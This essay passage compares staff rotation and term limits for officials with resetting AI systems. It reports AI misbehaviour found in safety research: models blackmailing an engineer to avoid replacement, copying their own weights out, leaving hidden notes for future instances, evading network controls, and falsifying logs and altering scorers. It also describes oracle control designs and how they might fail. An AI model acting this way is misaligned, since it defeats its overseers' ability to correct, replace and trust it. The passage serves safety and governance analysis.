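The FBI has had too few directors to show whether long service does harm. Researchers have had more success studying bribery, where an official and a firm need to trust each other, and repeated dealings build that trust. In 1998 the German federal government issued a directive to rotate staff in posts vulnerable to corruption, and customs services in some countries move officials between offices for the same reason, as U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* describes. Abbink's *Staff Rotation* (1999) tested the idea in a laboratory in Bonn.

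Each session had nine "firms" and nine "officials", most of them students, who played thirty rounds for money. In each round a firm could offer an official up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, and the experimenter tripled whatever the official accepted. The official then made either an honest decision, which paid both players 36 talers, or a crooked one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 talers from each of the sixteen other people in the session. Accepting a bribe carried a 0.3 percent chance that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing.

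In the bribery game, an official who cared only about money and would never meet the firm again would take the bribe and then decide honestly, because the crooked decision cost the official 6 talers. A firm that expected this would not pay. If the same two players met every round, the firm could keep paying as long as the official kept cooperating. When the firm paid 6 talers and the official made the crooked decision in return, each ended the round with 48 talers after a small transfer fee, 12 more than from an honest decision without a bribe.

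In an earlier experiment with fixed pairs, firms offered bribes averaging 2.93 talers a round. When Abbink matched firms and officials at random in every round, the average fell to 1.65. The share of corrupt decisions fell further, from 43.3 percent to 14.3 percent, partly because firms offered less and partly because officials who received an offer were less likely to do what the firm wanted.

Firms still offered bribes in about a third of rounds, and some officials returned favours to firms they might never meet again. The design also favoured rotation more than a real office would, because no government can give a firm a different official at every visit, and a real firm can ask around about a new official. Abbink presents the result as evidence of the direction of the effect, not its size, and notes that the experiment leaves out retraining and lost expertise. The version published in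 2004, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, reaches the same conclusion.

Later experiments mostly agree on how rotation affects officials but not on how it affects firms. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2020), rotation did not change the proportion of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer inefficient decisions. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* found that officials in both countries returned favours less often when they dealt with strangers. German participants who played firms also offered bribes less often under rotation. Rotation seems to work more reliably on the person who moves than on the people who stay and try to influence them.

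Outside the laboratory, it is hard to separate the effects of long service from its causes. A mayor who favours local builders may win re-election with their help, in which case favouritism would lead to long tenure rather than result from it. Coviello and Gagliarducci dealt with this by comparing Italian towns where the sitting mayor had barely won another term with towns where the mayor had barely lost. Luck largely decides very close elections, so the two groups of towns should otherwise be alike. Their data covered 28,058 auctions for public works in 3,878 municipalities between 2000 and 2005. Firms bid a percentage discount from a price set by an engineer, so a smaller discount meant a higher cost to the town.

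One more term for the same mayor reduced the number of bidders by about 11 percent and the winning discount by 5.7 percent. It made a local firm about 5 percent more likely to win, and it raised the tendency for the same firm to win repeatedly by 25.6 percent. An average project of 540,000 euros cost only about 3,400 euros (roughly 0.6 percent) more under a second-term mayor than under a first-term one. The repeat wins are more worrying as a sign of entrenchment, because they suggest that mayors and firms grow closer over time.

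A second comparison, which gave similar results, used the two-term limit that Italy introduced in March 1993. Earlier terms did not count, so a mayor who took office shortly before the reform could serve two more terms, while one who took office shortly after could serve only one more. Because the reform treated otherwise similar mayors differently, the researchers could separate the effect of years already served from the effect of being unable to run again. These effects are often hard to separate in research on term limits, because a politician in a final term has long experience and also cannot be re-elected.

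Projects under longer-serving mayors had longer delays, and these mayors paid more even for standardised goods, where quality varies less. Both findings are evidence against the explanation that experienced mayors pay more because they know which builders do good work. Newly elected mayors were more likely to replace the manager who ran the auctions, which suggests one way a relationship with builders might end. The researchers did not observe any bribes, and they describe their results as consistent with collusion, not as proof of it.

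The Bonn experiment and the Italian study both support the claim that officials and the people they deal with develop useful relationships over time, and that changing the official disrupts them. Neither measures entrenchment itself. In the experiment, nobody tried to remove the students playing officials, and many of the Italian mayors had only narrowly won reelection.

### What turnover costs

A new official has to learn the job, and sometimes so does a whole organisation. In Brazil, incoming mayors can replace many of the people who run municipal schools. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, also used close elections to study what happened when the mayor's party changed. One year after the election, the replacement rate was 28 percentage points higher for headmasters and 11 points higher for teachers in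 towns where a new party took over than in towns where the old party stayed. Test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. In their 2018 draft, they describe this difference as about a third of the effect of some of the most successful school reforms, such as smaller classes.

Two checks make the result more convincing. Non-municipal schools in the same towns showed no change in staff turnover or test scores, so a local recession or crime wave cannot explain the fall. The new mayors also did not spend less on education, and its share of the budget rose for a time. The new headmasters had less experience and the new teachers less education, but this accounted for only part of the damage. Staff also reported less teacher training, fewer council meetings and less collaboration. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the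 main results with minor differences in computation.

The Brazilian evidence is about politically motivated replacement of many people at once, so it probably overstates the disruption from moving one tax inspector to another town on a fixed schedule. But it does show that an organisation can lose more than what its departing members individually knew. Toral (2024), in *Turnover*, argues that governments that have lost an election also reshuffle staff before they leave, so disruption can begin before the successor takes office.

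Legislative term limits, which some American states have adopted, raise a different concern because they may weaken the legislature. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Report chronicles downside of term limits* (2006), a multi-state study found that less experienced legislators lost influence to governors and lobbyists. In the study's four in-depth case studies, legislators made many fewer changes to governors' budgets after the limits took effect. The Public Policy Institute of California found much the same in California. It also found that the legislature screened fewer bills and may have weakened its oversight of the executive, although its daily work had not changed radically.

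The evidence on lobbyists and staff is more divided. The Pew article says legislators with little time to learn the details have to rely on lobbyists for policy expertise and on staff for institutional knowledge. In Michigan, legislators still depended on both for information about bills, and the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Evaluating the effects of term limits on the Michigan Legislature* concludes that the limits had not ended "cozy relationships" with lobbyists. But Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Limits* reports mixed results for lobbyists, who must keep introducing themselves to new and sceptical members, and little sign of staff imposing their views. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes further, saying that limits have not strengthened interest groups, state bureaucracies or legislative staffs.

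The shift towards governors has better support, but its cause is still hard to establish. Some of the evidence comes from a survey sent to every state legislator in the country, 40 percent of whom responded. *Carey, Moncrief, Niemi, and Powell*, a set of notes on that work at adambrown.info, points out that states that adopted limits may have differed from the others beforehand. Perhaps their governors were already stronger. The budget studies avoid part of this problem because they compare the same legislatures before and after limits. Limits on legislators seem likely to help governors, while the effect on lobbyists probably varies from state to state.

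The Pew article also mentions a drawback that is in some tension with the bribery experiments. Lobbyists know when their dealings with a legislator will end, and in some cases this has led to unethical behaviour. Repeated dealings let two people sustain a corrupt bargain but also give each a reason not to deceive the other, and rotation weakens both effects.

### Replacing a person and restoring a state

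Resetting an AI delegate, like rotating an official, interrupts what builds up during a long period in office. But rotation also brings in another person with different motives. That can help even if the successor is no more virtuous, because a new mayor has no particular reason to protect the old mayor's builders and a new FBI director has less reason to hide a predecessor's mistakes. It can also make matters worse, as it did when Gray served the White House more readily than his post allowed. A restored AI, however, has the same weights and instructions as before, and so the same motives, or whatever functions as motives in the system.

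Suppose one candidate in ten would abuse a post, and nobody can tell in advance which one. A town that appoints ten unrelated people in succession has about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one abuser, but almost no chance of getting ten. Another town chooses an AI system with the same one-in-ten risk and uses it for ten terms, resetting it to its starting state between terms. If the system's conduct depends on its starting state and not on the cases it handles, this town has a 90 percent chance of ten good terms and a 10 percent chance of ten bad ones. Both towns average one bad term in ten. Resets make it less likely than rotation does that any abuse will occur, but if the starting state is bad, the abuse continues in every term.

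The people who deal with the delegate make this worse, because they still remember earlier dealings after it is reset. In Abbink's experiment, by contrast, rotation made the firm and the official strangers to each other. A hotel owner who discovered in June which argument persuades the permit system to bend a rule can use it again in July after a reset, and the system will probably respond in the same way, whereas a new human clerk might not.

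Resetting an AI system has an advantage over a term limit because it can erase memory. A term limit removes an official's authority but not their knowledge or contacts. Webster took nine years of knowledge of the FBI to the CIA, much as Sullivan had left with his knowledge of the wiretaps. A customs officer who moves to another port can still call the traders at the old one. If the town fully restores the permit system's January state and deletes the later copies, no version of the system retains any memory of the deputy mayor's request.

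But former officials can also be useful sources of information. A new director can ask the old one why a case stalled, and investigators can call former subordinates as witnesses. Much of what the Church Committee learned about Hoover's methods came from people who had worked for him. A full restore of the permit system would also remove the record of what the deputy mayor had asked for, unless the town kept a separate log.

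## When returning an AI to a vetted state prevents a build-up of power

Researchers proposed resets as a limit on an AI's power well before language models could do the work of officials. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) looked at ways to control an *oracle*, an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. One precaution they reported, suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord, was to reset the oracle after each answer.

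Ord's precaution addresses manipulation that takes more than one conversation. Suppose an oracle answers questions from the same twelve officials for a year. It could learn that one is in debt and another hates being contradicted, and it could offer a useful answer now in return for more freedom later. An oracle that returns to its starting state after every answer learns none of this, and it can't follow up on a bargain because it doesn't remember making it. If its goals also concern only its current run, it gains nothing from a plan that would succeed next year.

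That last condition may not hold. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom recognised that the precaution fails if the oracle values the future of any similar system. A restored system keeps the aims that were already in its weights. People make wills although they won't see the results, and an AI with a similar concern for its successors could act on it without remembering anything.

Suppose the town resets its AI permit system every night, and the system's weights happen to bias it towards whatever keeps permit systems in use. Each morning's session starts without notes but with the same bias. When the council asks whether to hire another clerk, that day's session advises against it. Over a few years the town might become quite dependent on the system, even though no session knew what the others had done.

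### Aims that reach beyond one session

In that example, the sessions help one another through their effects on the town. Writers on AI forums have described another possibility, in which separate runs cooperate without any contact. Identical copies that face the same choice will probably choose alike, and a system that took this into account might choose as if it were deciding for all of them. Suppose one slightly misleading permit condition achieves nothing, but thirty would make the town unable to manage without the system. A session that considered only its own effect would have no reason to add the condition, but a session that expected twenty-nine others to act as it did would have a reason, even if its memory had been cleared.

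Armstrong took up this objection in a forum post, *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, arguing that several oracles, each limited to short answers, could together assemble a dangerous message that none could have sent alone. He added that whether they would do so depends on how they make decisions, their incentives and the operators' precautions. The argument is theoretical, but a simpler version of the problem requires no clever reasoning by the AI. Copies with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes in similar cases, and 3,000 small errors in one direction add up whether or not the AI aimed at the total in any session.

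Some designers have tried to remove the motive for long plans by rewarding a system only for its current *episode*, a stretch of activity that ends with a reward and a fresh start. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two such oracles. As a worst case, the paper assumes that each oracle is extremely intelligent, that at least one of the answers it could think of would lead people to release it, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward.

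Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After it answers, a random process decides, with a small probability, to hide the answer from everyone. If this happens, an automatic system waits until the truth is known and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the operators shut the oracle down with no reward, and only then read what it wrote. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

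where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score that is highest on average when the oracle gives its honest expectation. One such score is −(F − o)². An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the oracle gets no reward in any case where it has readers.

The drawback is that the oracle predicts a world in which nobody saw its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, in a simulation where published forecasts affected the results. A company that would have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. After hiding one oracle's answer, the operators also must not ask a second oracle the same question, even if the second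 is a restarted copy of the first, because the first might then be predicting a world that the second had influenced.

The other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, chooses from a short list of answers that people have already judged safe. For the permit system, the list might be "approve", "refuse" and "refer to a human". Its reward must also be limited to one episode, because an oracle seeking reward over many questions might give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous in combination. The same danger arises if the operators divide one question between two oracles and can't score either answer until they have both, so they should check and reward the first answer before running the second oracle.

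These designs only partly address the forum objection. In the same post, Armstrong wrote that two counterfactual oracles would be enough for a trade. Each could use its message to describe a new AI that, once built, would arrange the highest reward for the other oracle. An oracle loses nothing by sending this message, because it earns no reward when people read its answer. A reply to *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* argued that making oracles short-sighted would not solve this, and suggested having each one answer as if every process that works like it had returned a blank.

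Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) also rely on a physical barrier in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their system runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave. By then the system has received all the reward it can get for that episode, so influencing the outside world can't earn it more. They argue that under certain assumptions the system eventually has no incentive to seek outside power, and they prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. But nobody can run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it. A permit delegate also couldn't work in a sealed room, because the town wants its decisions to take effect outside.

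A system's aims may extend beyond its training episode, even if the episode is well designed. Carlsmith discusses this in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well during training in order to gain power later. A developer who rewards a system for collecting gold coins within ten minutes might get one that wants coins only within that time, or one that wants as many coins as possible for all time. Both could earn the same reward in training. Similarly, evolution never selected humans for their effects on what happens in a trillion years, yet some people care about that.

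It can also be hard to tell how long an episode really is. Carlsmith separates the unit that developers choose to call an episode, such as one chat, from the period over which training puts pressure on the system, which may be longer. Krueger and colleagues (2020) showed the difference in experiments where each day an agent could take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. One common training method taught agents to take the point, but another, Q-learning, sometimes taught them to give. Some agents gave almost 90 percent of the time, although the algorithm was supposed to ignore reward from later days.

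According to Carlsmith, Q-learning keeps something like a running average of the reward that has followed each action. An agent that usually gives usually starts the day with 10 points from the day before, so its average for giving looks good even though it lost a point each time it gave. The daily boundary did not stop the agent from making choices that benefited it the next day.

A town that buys its permit system from a developer can end a session whenever it likes, so it can enforce the part of Ord's precaution that removes accumulated knowledge. But it had no say in which episodes the developer rewarded during training, so it has to take it largely on trust that the system has no longer-term aims.

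### How much influence a reset leaves behind

Resets limit a delegate's informal power to what it can build up between resets, but only if all of that power is inside the system. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, some of the power can be outside it.

Let a delegate's influence grow by g units a month. A share s of each month's growth stays inside the system, and the rest becomes outside influence. The town resets the delegate every T months, which removes everything inside and nothing outside. Just before the reset at month t, the delegate's influence is

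sgT + (1 − s)gt

The first term is what has built up inside since the previous reset. The second is everything that has built up outside since the delegate started work, and it keeps growing however often the town resets the system. With g = 1, the delegate has this much influence after ten years, or 120 months:

| Resets | s = 0.8 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 120 |
| Every year | 33.6 | 98.4 |
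| Every month | 24.8 | 96.2 |
| Every day | 24.0 | 96.0 |

Resets clearly help in the left-hand column, where most influence stays inside the delegate. But moving from monthly to daily resets removes less than one unit, whereas keeping monthly resets and raising s from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the total to 12.9. Once a delegate has served for a while, the share of influence outside the delegate matters more than the frequency of resets. The outside part becomes larger than the inside part when t exceeds sT/(1 − s). With s = 0.8, this happens after four months with monthly resets and after four years with annual resets.

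Suppose the town can no longer realistically remove the delegate once its influence reaches 50. Without resets, this takes 50 months. With monthly resets, it takes about 246 months if s is 0.8, but only 62 if s is 0.2. Resets therefore delay entrenchment by about sixteen years in the first case and one year in the second, but don't prevent it in either.

The formula assumes that outside influence never fades, which is too pessimistic, because people forget, retire and find other ways of doing things. If outside influence fades by 5 percent a month, it levels off when the monthly loss equals the monthly gain. For s = 0.8, the monthly gain is 0.2 units, so outside influence settles near 0.2/0.05 = 4 units. For s = 0.2, the gain is 0.8 units, so it settles near 16 units.

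Resets are more valuable when effects outside the system fade. At s = 0.8, monthly resets keep the total below 5 indefinitely. Without resets, the total would be about 100 after ten years if what the system stores inside doesn't fade. Resetting only once a year would let the total reach about 13.6. A town whose delegate has only small or short-lived effects outside the system could reasonably rely on resets for most of its protection.

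The model leaves out interactions between the two parts. A delegate that has forgotten the deputy mayor's request can't use it to win favours elsewhere, so a reset may also slow the growth of outside influence. But applicants who remember an old arrangement can rebuild some of what the reset removed. A town would find it hard to measure s directly. The Hoover case suggests that s is low for a human official, since his protection came mostly from other people and from files. It could be much higher for an AI delegate that keeps its knowledge in one memory store and has no allies in Congress.

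### Periodic recovery of compromised servers

Computer security has a working example of resets with a mathematical guarantee. *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (Castro and Liskov, 2000) describes a system designed to keep a service running correctly even while an attacker controls some of the computers behind it. In a *Byzantine fault*, a component may do anything, including appearing to work normally, so an operator can't wait for a compromised machine to look suspicious before resetting it.

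Their system runs the service on several servers, called replicas, which all carry out the same requests in the same order. A service with 3f + 1 replicas can tolerate f faulty ones, so four replicas can tolerate one. A client accepts a result once f + 1 replicas have sent the same reply, because at least one of those replicas must be working correctly.

Earlier systems could guarantee this only if no more than f replicas failed during the whole life of the service. An attacker who captured one server in January and a second in June would have defeated a group of four. Castro and Liskov's system restores each replica on a schedule, so the limit applies only within a *window of vulnerability*, which depends on how long a faulty replica can go before it recovers and how often the machines change their cryptographic keys. The guarantee holds however many servers an attacker captures over the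 years, provided fewer than a third are faulty within any one window. In tests with four replicas, windows of two to ten minutes had little effect on the speed of the service.

Each server has a timer that periodically hands control to a small recovery program in read-only memory. An attacker who has taken over the server's software, but can't physically reach the machine, shouldn't be able to delay the timer or alter the program. During recovery, the server adopts new keys, so anyone who copied the old ones can't impersonate it. It also checks its stored data against the other replicas and replaces anything out of date or corrupt. The servers recover at staggered times, so no more than f are recovering at once.

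With this method, an attacker's gains no longer add up across windows, as the simple argument for resets predicts. A recovering server keeps its legitimate data because the other replicas hold good copies of it. But the town has only one permit system, so clearing its memory erases the advice about drainage plans along with the note on the deputy mayor. A town could run several copies and compare their notes, at some expense.

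Castro and Liskov point out that replication helps little if the replicas tend to fail together. Four copies of a model with identical weights would probably all give the same bad answer, and a vote among them would then not correct it. To make servers less likely to fail together, operators can use different operating systems, separately written versions of the service and different administrators, or generate a modified version of the software at each recovery. The nearest equivalent for a town would be to use models from unrelated developers.

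Periodic recovery also works only against attacks that take longer than the window. A ten-minute schedule does not stop an attacker who can capture enough servers in one minute. The later version of the work, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), notes that a faulty replica may leak information to an attacker. The attacker still has that information after the server is repaired.

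### What approval of the starting state secures

The value of a reset depends on how well the town tested the state it restores. Frequent resets make the testing easier. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI systems could be tested extensively on the situations that come up most often in their particular tasks. Those tests are more informative if the system always starts a task in the state the testers examined.

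Suppose permit applications come in 20 kinds. If the system resets after every application, it always starts from the same state and handles one of 20 kinds of case, so the town can test each kind many times. If it resets after every three applications, earlier cases can affect later ones, and there are 8,000 possible sequences. At the town's rate of 250 applications a month, monthly resets allow 20²⁵⁰ sequences, a number with 326 digits. Most of the differences between these sequences wouldn't matter, and nobody needs to test them all, but a delegate that has worked for a year without a reset is in a state that no tester has seen.

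The approved copy is also useful for comparison. Finnveden and colleagues mention that an AI system might endorse options that less-informed versions of itself strongly reject. The town could give an unusual hotel application both to the delegate that has served since January and to a fresh copy of the January state. If they disagree, the delegate may know more or may have drifted, and an official would have a reason to find out which. This comparison would not reveal a flaw that both copies share.

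A flaw in the approved state comes back with every reset. Suppose that state mishandles one case in 1,000, perhaps by giving way when an applicant claims to be writing on the mayor's behalf. If the town tests it on 300 cases, there is a 74 percent chance of missing the flaw. The system then goes into service and makes about three such errors a year, and restoring the January copy every night doesn't reduce that number. Because resets preserve whatever was approved, a government might also use them to keep its own regime unchanged.

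An approval also becomes outdated. If the national building code changes in April, the January copy applies the old rules until someone gives it the new ones. The town can add the new code to each session's context, but even this small addition changes what the testers approved. The more the town has to add after each reset, the less it can learn from its original tests about how the system will behave.

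### Leverage gained within one session

All of this depends on the assumption that influence takes time to build up, as Hoover's did. But in experiments that Anthropic published in 2025 on what it called *agentic misalignment*, AI models gained leverage over a person almost immediately.

The researchers placed models in simulated companies and gave them control of an email account, according to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025). Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes an early version of the best-known scenario from Anthropic's safety report on its Claude 4 models. In that version, the emails implied that the model would soon go offline and be replaced by another AI, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Nobody told the model to connect the two facts, but Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the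 affair if the replacement went ahead.

Anthropic then tested 16 models and found the problem in other developers' models too. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of trials. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account of the same research, quotes typical reasoning from a version of the scenario in which the model's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. The model reasoned that it could not pursue this goal after being decommissioned, and concluded that the most effective response was to use the affair against the manager responsible. It acknowledged that this "could be considered blackmail".

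The experiments count against the simple premise that entrenchment grows with time in office. The model had no years of service, loyal colleagues or files of its own. It only had to read the damaging information already in the company's email. In the formula for influence, this adds a term that depends on what the system can read in one session and doesn't shrink as resets become more frequent. A restored copy would have no memory of the affair, but it could learn about it again from the same emails. Restoring the model also wouldn't retract a threat that the earlier copy had already sent to Kyle.

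Leverage over one person is much less than entrenchment. Kyle might ignore the threat, or show it to his employer, who would have a strong reason to turn the system off. DeLoach's attempt to frighten Roy Elson failed in much the same way. But in the experiment the target was the person about to replace the system, and delaying one person for an afternoon might be enough to prevent a reset.

The scenario was deliberately artificial. The emails revealed both a threat to the model and a secret it could use for blackmail, which rarely appear together in real offices. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the purpose was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The 96 percent rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a deployed system would attempt blackmail, but it does show that the models could find the leverage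 and would use it under some conditions.

Later research gives the objection some support. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers attribute the problem mainly to a gap in training. Almost all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats, with little on how to behave when using tools such as an email account. This explanation makes the behaviour look less like a settled desire to survive. But a model that mistakes a real situation for a story could still harm someone in Kyle's position, because the emails it sends would be real.

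Anthropic reported in May 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on this evaluation, with no blackmail. One effective method was to train the model on conversations in which it gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. These conversations were quite different from the test, because the model was not under threat and had no tools.

In a sample of reasoning from a model trained in this way, the model still noticed the affair and listed blackmail as its first option, but it rejected the idea as manipulative, noted that the company's leaders had approved the shutdown, and decided to comply. The model could still find leverage within one session, so the protection came from its unwillingness to use it. A town that didn't want to depend on that alone could also limit the system's access, since a permit system doesn't need to read the deputy mayor's private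 correspondence.

The same research shows that training can improve an AI's test scores without improving its behavior in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 directly on scenarios that resembled the tests. With about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave, the average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3 percent, and with a larger set to about 1 percent. But training on close copies of the test did not reduce misconduct on separate audits of other situations. Training on the advice conversations produced the same gains on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also did better on the broader audit.

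Anthropic had used training of the first kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A town that approved its delegate on the blackmail test alone could have chosen Sonnet 4.5 with confidence, and every reset would have restored the faults that the test had missed. Opus 4.5 did well on the broader audits too, but Kutasov and colleagues say their methods can't rule out situations in which it would take catastrophic action on its own.

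## Influence that survives outside the system

Restoring an AI delegate returns a tested system to a town that the previous copy has spent months changing. Most of Hoover's power lay outside him, in his supporters, staff and files, and some of a delegate's influence may likewise survive a reset. The delegate can leave traces in records, other AI systems, people and institutions, and some of these are much harder to remove than others.

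### Records that a restored system reads again

Suppose the town restores the January copy of its permit system, memory included, and the next morning the system opens the file on the hotel. In July, before the reset, the system had added a note to that file that the mayor's office supports the scheme and the neighbours have dropped their objections. The restored system has no memory of July, but it reads the note and has no particular reason to doubt it. The same could happen with a template letter or a comment in the script that calculates fees. The town can't simply return its files to their January state, because they are also the legal record of 3,000 applications.

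A file can carry influence past a reset only if one copy of the AI system writes something that would steer its successors and a successor follows it, and testers have seen both behaviors.

Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 saved before training was complete. Its summary appears in Anthropic's 2025 system card for the model. Apollo found that the snapshot sometimes left hidden notes to future instances of itself to try to undermine its developers' intentions, though these attempts would probably not have worked in practice. Most of the tests told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and the snapshot had a serious fault that made it defer to harmful instructions. Anthropic believes the final model behaves much like its other models in such scenarios, but it had no results from Apollo's tests on that version. The notes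 are therefore evidence that a model can think of leaving messages for its successors, but poor evidence of how often a deployed model would do so.

In another test, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 that it had copied itself out of the company's servers without permission, and that a file recorded its progress. The model read the file and carried on without questioning whether it should. Anthropic interpreted this as excessive deference to the user, in this case a past instance of the model. Ordinary training had done little to discourage the behaviour, which largely remained in the released version, although the model seldom began such an escape by itself. A town should probably worry more about this readiness to carry on than about hidden notes, because it doesn't require a plot. An honest mistake from July, or a line that an applicant talked the system into adding, would reach the January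 copy in the same way.

Deleting the records may not be enough, as OpenAI found in 2026 when it tried something similar. Between May and July, agents in its internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts the incident from a brief by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board. Within days of the evaluations restarting, the agents built a new one. OpenAI had cleared the outside store, which a reset leaves alone, but whatever had led the agents to set up a board was presumably still in the models or in their tasks. If it was in the weights from the start, clearing the models' memories as well would not have helped.

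The town could instead label every entry the system has written and instruct a restored copy to trust those entries no more than it would a letter from an applicant. Rosenbacke and colleagues also recommend that the record of an agent's actions come only from the system that monitored it. In the OpenAI incident, agents altered the scorer that graded them and falsified their activity logs.

### Other AI systems

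By the autumn the town may have other AI systems alongside the permit system, with one answering tax questions, another drafting the council's minutes, and all of them reading and writing in one shared workspace. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, by Alex Mallen, describes how values might spread between instances in this situation. Mallen imagines an AI that in some contexts notices it dislikes how its developer handles AI welfare. It usually does nothing drastic, but occasionally it leaves a prominent note that makes later instances care more about the matter. Over time the concern could grow strong enough to motivate taking power from the developer. Mallen expects dangerous values in particular to spread this way, because an instance that wants long-term influence has a motive to shape its successors.

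Whether such notes die out depends on how many new ones each note leads to. In an invented example, 40 sessions read a note before somebody archives it, and one reader in 50 writes a similar note, so each note leads to 0.8 others on average. A chain that starts with one note then produces about five in total, since 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If notes stay in the workspace twice as long, each leads to 1.6 others, and the number can keep growing. Resetting the permit system alone changes these figures only a little, because the other systems still read the workspace.

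Mallen thinks tests before deployment could miss this, because the change may come from many small steps over a deployment much larger than any audit. The countermeasures in the post include keeping several independent memory banks, running some instances with no memory, and periodically deleting memories or returning to an earlier checkpoint. The post also suggests having a copy of the AI monitor the rest without access to the shared memories. That monitor can't pick up a bad idea from the workspace, but it may fail to recognise a bad action because it lacks context. Mallen calls the risk speculative and knew of no clear example. The message board at OpenAI let instances communicate, but it is not an example of values spreading between them.

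Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that traits can also pass from one model to another through training. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded everything except plain numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on what was left. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training. Numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect. In another version, the first model had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code, and the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A copy of the original model trained on the remaining numbers still gave malicious answers to almost 10 percent of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none.

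The explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. Let Δ be a small change in weights that gave the first model its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how a model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The outputs of the two models then differ by about JΔ. Training the second model to imitate the first moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, and the overlap between that movement and the original change is

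Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

Imitation therefore never moves the second model away from the trait, and usually moves it closer, whatever the text is about. This argument covers only small changes, so the evidence for larger ones has to come from the experiments.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different originals, and it also disappeared when the second model was only shown the numbers in its context, without being trained on them. So the tax assistant won't pick up the permit system's traits in this way by reading its letters. But if the supplier trained next year's tax assistant on a year of permit letters and the town then restored the January permit system, the restored system would work beside a model that might have picked up traits from the December version. The owl experiment is a problem for resets because the preference was only in the first model's instructions,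 which vanish at the end of a session, and it still got into another model's weights. To undo that, the supplier would have to roll back the second model too and would need to know which texts had gone into the training.

A reset also does not affect unauthorised copies of the system elsewhere. In a few of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 sent what it took to be its own weights to an outside server. In one test, it did this after finding evidence that its makers were about to retrain it for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. It then wrote a log explaining the decision to future instances. Anthropic found this behaviour rare and difficult to elicit, and thinks its security would stop a real attempt.

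### People who want a model back

A reader of Mallen's post asked whether humans could serve as a long-term memory between prompts. The hotel owner already does this by remembering which argument worked in June. People can also become attached to a system and resist losing it.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's standard model, from the menu. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers could have it back. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and that the earlier complaints had helped to shape the personality of newer models. Users petitioned and protested again, but OpenAI went ahead.

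No reset would have weakened this following, since the protesters were asking for a freshly restored GPT-4o. OpenAI had already rolled the model back once, in April 2025, after an update made it excessively flattering. Wiping its memories of its users might have upset people who valued a shared history, but much of the attachment was to its manner, which comes from the weights.

GPT-4o held no office, and nobody has shown that it set out to win supporters, although training a model partly on users' approval favours one that people like. A following can still entrench a system that never sought it, because entrenchment is about how hard the system is to remove. A councillor who would lose an election for switching off a popular permit system has the same reason to leave it on whether or not it tried to become popular. Hoover's public admirers, including those he had done nothing to recruit,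 protected him in the same way.

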